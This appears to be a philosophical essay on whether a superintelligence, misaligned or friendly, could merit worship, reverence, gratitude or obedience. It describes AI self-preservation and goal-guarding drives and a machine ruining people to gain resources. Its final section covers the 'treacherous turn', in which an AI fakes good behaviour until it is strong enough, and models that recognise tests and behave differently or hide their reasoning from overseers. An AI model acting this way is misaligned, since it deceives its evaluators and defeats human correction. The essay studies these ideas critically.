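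Theists believe that God made everything and has irresistible power, so they rarely have to choose which of these gives God authority. They would have to choose in the case of a machine that became more powerful than the engineers who made it. If authority comes from making, the engineers should command the machine, but if it comes from irresistible power, as Hobbes thought, the machine should command them.

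### Intelligence without goodness

A superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses human beings in nearly every field. It is misaligned if its goals conflict with human interests or values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known argument against the common assumption that a being so much wiser than people would also be morally better.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind with superhuman intelligence could use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and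 could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it does not imply that they are all equally likely or equally easy to build.

One objection to the idea of a misaligned superintelligence is that it would discover what is right and then do it. Bostrom replies that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty people need to understand them. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, has some sympathy with the objection and mentions a similar argument of Swinburne's about God. As Luck (2024) summarises it in *Freedom, AI and God*, a being that knew everything would know which action was best, and if it were also perfectly free, meaning that nothing non-rational influenced it, it would always do what it believed best.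 Swinburne's argument doesn't cover a machine that got its goals from its designers or from an accident in training, because such a machine would not be perfectly free in this sense, however much it knew.

A misaligned superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as surviving, keeping their goals from changing and acquiring resources. Those resources could include human bodies and whatever people need to live. A superintelligence whose goal was to count grains of sand might ruin people's lives to use their land.

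### The grounds of worship

The table applies the proposed grounds of worship to such a machine.

| Ground | What the machine would have | Which attitudes that could support |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Vast but finite power, perhaps more than humanity could resist | Fear and awe, and on Hobbes's view honour |
| Knowledge | Far more than any person has, but not omniscience | Awe, and trust only if it is honest |
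| Excellence | Brilliance without goodness | Admiration for particular abilities |
| Holiness | Strangeness, and perhaps allure | Feelings like those Otto describes, without the worth he thought they revealed |
| Creation | None, since people made it | None |
| Benefit | Possibly a great deal, but without goodwill | Gladness, and gratitude only on a minority view |

Hobbes provides the strongest argument for honouring a misaligned superintelligence. Geach's argument would not apply, because the machine would neither have made us nor have unlimited power over us. But humans could be unable to resist a being that was not almighty, so a follower of Hobbes could say that such a machine may rule people without their agreement and that they ought to honour it for its power. The machine might even satisfy Hobbes's early definition of reverence, since people could correctly believe that a machine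 whose goal was counting sand had no wish to harm them, even while it was taking their land.

This position is consistent, but it makes the machine's right to rule depend on other people's weakness. If someone found a reliable way to switch it off, it would lose that right, although its character had not changed. Hobbes could accept this, since he thought an able general was worth less in peacetime. But people who revere a being usually think they are responding to its character, and they would learn nothing new about that by finding a way to switch it off.

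Knowledge normally earns trust only when it comes with honesty. If a system deceived people whenever deception served its goal, greater knowledge would make it a more dangerous adviser. Knowledge can still inspire awe. McArthur (2023), in *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, predicted that people would soon worship chatbots, which he thought resembled gods and prophets because they seem to know everything, create poems and pictures almost instantly, feel no hunger or pain, offer guidance and never die. He also noted that a chatbot might ask for devotion, as Microsoft's Bing did in 2023 when it told a reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. McArthur argued that governments should give AI-based religions the same legal protection as other religions. His argument supports tolerating the worshippers, whether or not anything they worship deserves it.

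A misaligned superintelligence could have real excellences. If it found a beautiful proof, a mathematician would be right to admire the proof and the ability behind it. Adams might even count the proof as a faint likeness of God. But worship is directed at the being as a whole, and a person can admire a forger's brushwork without admiring the forger. On the maximal-excellence account, the machine would lack moral goodness, which is one of the perfections a being needs to be worthy of worship and the one most people care about most.

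Holiness is harder to rule out, because a superintelligence could produce much of what Otto described. It might seem uncanny and overpowering, and its reasoning might be impossible to follow. Danaher quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who says that such a machine would be "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of". Otto probably would not have called that mysterious, since he denied that clockwork is mysterious just because people cannot follow how it works. The machine would more clearly fail Murphy's test, on which holiness makes union with a being overwhelmingly desirable. Someone might long to merge with it, but being absorbed into a sand-counting project would not be good for anyone.

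The machine did not create us, but creation could become relevant if it later made people of its own. Brecka quotes Bostrom's earlier remark that those who ran a simulated world would in some ways be like gods to its inhabitants. But if the machine owes no worship to the engineers who built it, it is hard to see why those people should owe it worship just for having made them.

### Provided for by accident

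Suppose a superintelligence has the single goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. It surrounds its computers with thick walls to keep out the weather, and people discover that the spaces inside the walls make warm, dry homes. The algae it grows to clean its cooling water are nutritious. A chemical it adds to the pipes to prevent slime also cures most infections. Within a generation, nobody nearby is homeless, hungry or seriously ill. The machine knows that people live there but takes no account of them, because they don't affect its calculations.

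Awe would fit the machine because it is vast and nobody can understand most of what it does. But awe would fit equally well if the algae were poisonous and the people were starving, so their awe is not a response to anything the machine has done for them.

The people have good reason to be glad that the machine exists, but on the usual view they owe it no gratitude, because it has shown them no goodwill. Someone who thinks that even accidental benefits call for thanks might still see nothing wrong with an annual festival of thanksgiving.

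Now suppose the machine finds a strain of algae that cleans the water slightly better but is toxic to humans. It switches strains immediately, and people begin to starve. The residents have learned something about the machine, but its goal and its attitude to them are the same as before. Anyone who thinks reverence would be unfitting after the switch should therefore think it was unfitting before, because nothing that could make a being worthy of reverence has changed.

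Obeying the machine could sometimes be sensible. If it warned people to stay out of a tunnel, they would be foolish to go in, and if its warnings had always been accurate, they would do well to follow them without working out the dangers for themselves. This resembles deferring to an expert, but the warnings help people only while the machine's needs happen to coincide with theirs. People can also heed the warnings without thinking that the machine has any claim on them, just as they leave a building when a smoke alarm goes off. If the machine ordered them to hand over their children because it wanted the space, its record of accurate warnings would give them no reason to think the order right, though fear might still give them a reason to comply.

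### A good that does not favour human beings

Oxford University Press's essay *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) raises the possibility of a superintelligence with good values that leave no room for humans. It attributes to David Hume the view that learning more shows people how to get what they want but does not change what they ultimately want, and to Kant the view that some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

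Popular discussions of superintelligence usually take Hume's view, which the essay calls reasonable for many machines. But it argues that a machine could be reliably good to people only if it understood what it is like to have goals that can be thwarted and experiences that can be distressing. Such a machine would be a rational agent, so if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. In trying to understand the universe, it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and freely adopt that purpose. The essay warns that people might be irrelevant to it, in which case a machine designed to be friendly might, with regret, set them aside.

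On Murphy's account, a being could be perfect without looking after us, which makes it easier to take seriously the idea that a misaligned superintelligence could be good. People can also respect someone who decides against them, as when a farmer loses a boundary dispute but thinks the judge was fair. If a superintelligence weighed human interests correctly and found that something else mattered more, people might have to admit that it was good, even as they lost everything.

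But the essay's machine concludes that people do not matter at all, not just that they matter less than something else, and this is very hard to believe of creatures who can suffer. Kant's own theory does not support that conclusion, because he thought that every rational being has a dignity that others must respect, and human beings would not lose theirs if a more intelligent rational being appeared. Other theories might also hold that the values of rational agents converge, but people would need a reason to think that those values were good. Calling them "good" in a sense unrelated to kindness or fairness would invite Mill's reply to Mansel.

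Even if there were such a purpose, the machine would only be serving it. Someone convinced that the purpose was good might have grounds for revering it, or the God whose purpose it was. The machine would be more like a prophet, and most monotheists think worshipping prophets is a mistake.

### Kind masters

Most people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it cares about human welfare. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if our owners were kind.

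Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of those affected, as they judge them. A dog whose owner lets it run all over the house is still unfree, because the owner could shut the door at any time. In Sparrow's view, a democratic government can be compatible with freedom because citizens can challenge what it does and, in the end, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would live at its mercy even if it never wanted to harm them.

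Sparrow considers building a machine that could never want to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that a machine with its desires fixed would count as an agent. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He expects that people would fail this test with a superintelligence and would pander to it much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people have strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

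Luck replies that the same argument applies to God. God could also interfere in people's choices without their consent, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck examines several differences between God and a friendly superintelligence and finds none that exempts God from the argument. God's goodness does not exempt him, since Sparrow thinks a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Luck argues that God's inability to have evil desires does not exempt him either, because if God can be an agent despite that inability, a machine that cannot stop being friendly might be an agent too.

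Luck thinks the mistake is to assume that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which human beings, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In one version their superintelligence cannot act against their wishes, and they wipe out or subdue all other sentient life. In the other it stops them. The second future is clearly better, although the machine dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free, which means as free as possible while still letting someone interfere when that is right. He also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have a power over their children that amounts to domination, because the children would lose more important goods without it.

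Luck's example shows that domination can be worth accepting, and Sparrow does not quite deny this, since he allows that people should agree to become a machine's pets in some circumstances. They disagree largely about how valuable freedom is and whether anyone should expect to get the right kind of machine. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind. The comparison with parents is less persuasive, as Luck partly concedes, because parents' power over their children fades as the children grow up, while a superintelligence's power over humanity might never end.

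Even if Luck is right that a good superintelligence would not wrong people by dominating them, it might not deserve their worship. A good lifeguard can rightly order swimmers out of the sea, but nobody worships lifeguards. If the machine really cared about people, they should thank it. They might also trust it and, if its character were far better than theirs, revere it. Worship in the Warmkes' sense would require absolute submission, which is hard to justify toward something finite that could make mistakes.

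Someone who agrees with McCoy that a being can be worthy of worship without being perfect could not rule out worshipping a good enough machine. One strange consequence is that a machine worthy of worship could produce a thousand others just as worthy, since, as Bostrom points out, software can make exact copies of itself. She would also need to know whether the machine was conscious. A machine might help people with perfect reliability without being conscious, and if Nelson Pike was right that worshippers treat their object as conscious, worshipping such a machine would not be fitting.

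Sparrow's remark about pandering raises a further doubt about reverence toward a friendly machine. People who depended on it for everything would have good reason to persuade themselves that it was wonderful. They might be right, but they could not easily tell whether they revered it because it was good or because it fed them.

### Good conduct under observation

People judge whether someone is good mainly by what she does. They could try to do the same with a superintelligence by keeping it in a simulated world, giving it many chances to do harm, and releasing it only if it never took them. Bostrom objects that a badly motivated machine would also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, a change he calls the "treacherous turn".

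Danaher notices that some theists reason in a similar way. Suffering that seems pointless is evidence against a perfectly good God, but sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so people know too little to infer that suffering *is* pointless from the fact that it seems so. Both arguments hold that we can't reliably judge a far superior mind by how it appears to us, but sceptical theists use this to defend God's goodness, while Bostrom uses it to doubt that a machine that seems good really is.

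Critics say sceptical theism proves too much. If God may have unknown reasons for letting a child suffer, someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree might wonder whether untying her would prevent some greater good. God might also have unknown reasons to lie in scripture. Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument has similar problems. They could show that Bostrom's standard is absurd, like refusing to believe the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises do not guarantee it. Or they could show that people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and shut down all research on artificial intelligence. Danaher sees a reason to prefer the second conclusion. God is supposed to have made everything, so everything people observe is some evidence of his intentions, but people would see a machine only in a few artificial tests. In a later summary for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, he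 admitted going too far in suggesting that an existing system might already be hiding its abilities, because engineers know a good deal about how those systems work.

The comparison with the sunrise seems wrong, because the sun has no reason to mislead anyone. How much a clean record proves depends on how likely a bad machine would be to have one. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad machine misbehaves in one in ten of the tests it does not recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognised none of a hundred tests, its chance of passing them all would be about one in 38,000, and a perfect score would be excellent evidence that it was good. If it recognised ninety of them, the chance would be about one in three, and a perfect score would be very weak evidence. Good behaviour is therefore strong evidence only if the tests are hard to recognise.

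Current AI systems, which are not superintelligent, can already recognise many tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 language models which was which. Given one record of each kind, the models would have picked out the test 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show whether models notice tests, or act on noticing them, when unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

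Evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is weaker. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found that three of them acted unsafely less often when their written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. One model's rate was 24 per cent when its reasoning suggested this and 39 per cent when it did not. The difference could also arise if the tasks that look most like tests are the most obviously dangerous. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes, and one model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, then carried out the instruction anyway.

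A worshipper of God faces a version of this problem, because an almighty deceiver could also fake a good record. But people may be able to examine a machine in ways they can't examine God, by studying its training and internal workings as well as its behaviour. Bostrom warns that a sufficiently intelligent machine might expect this and disguise its thinking too. If he is right, the most impressive machines will also be the ones whose goodness is hardest to check, and anyone who submitted absolutely to one would have given up the chance to change her mind if it turned out to be bad.
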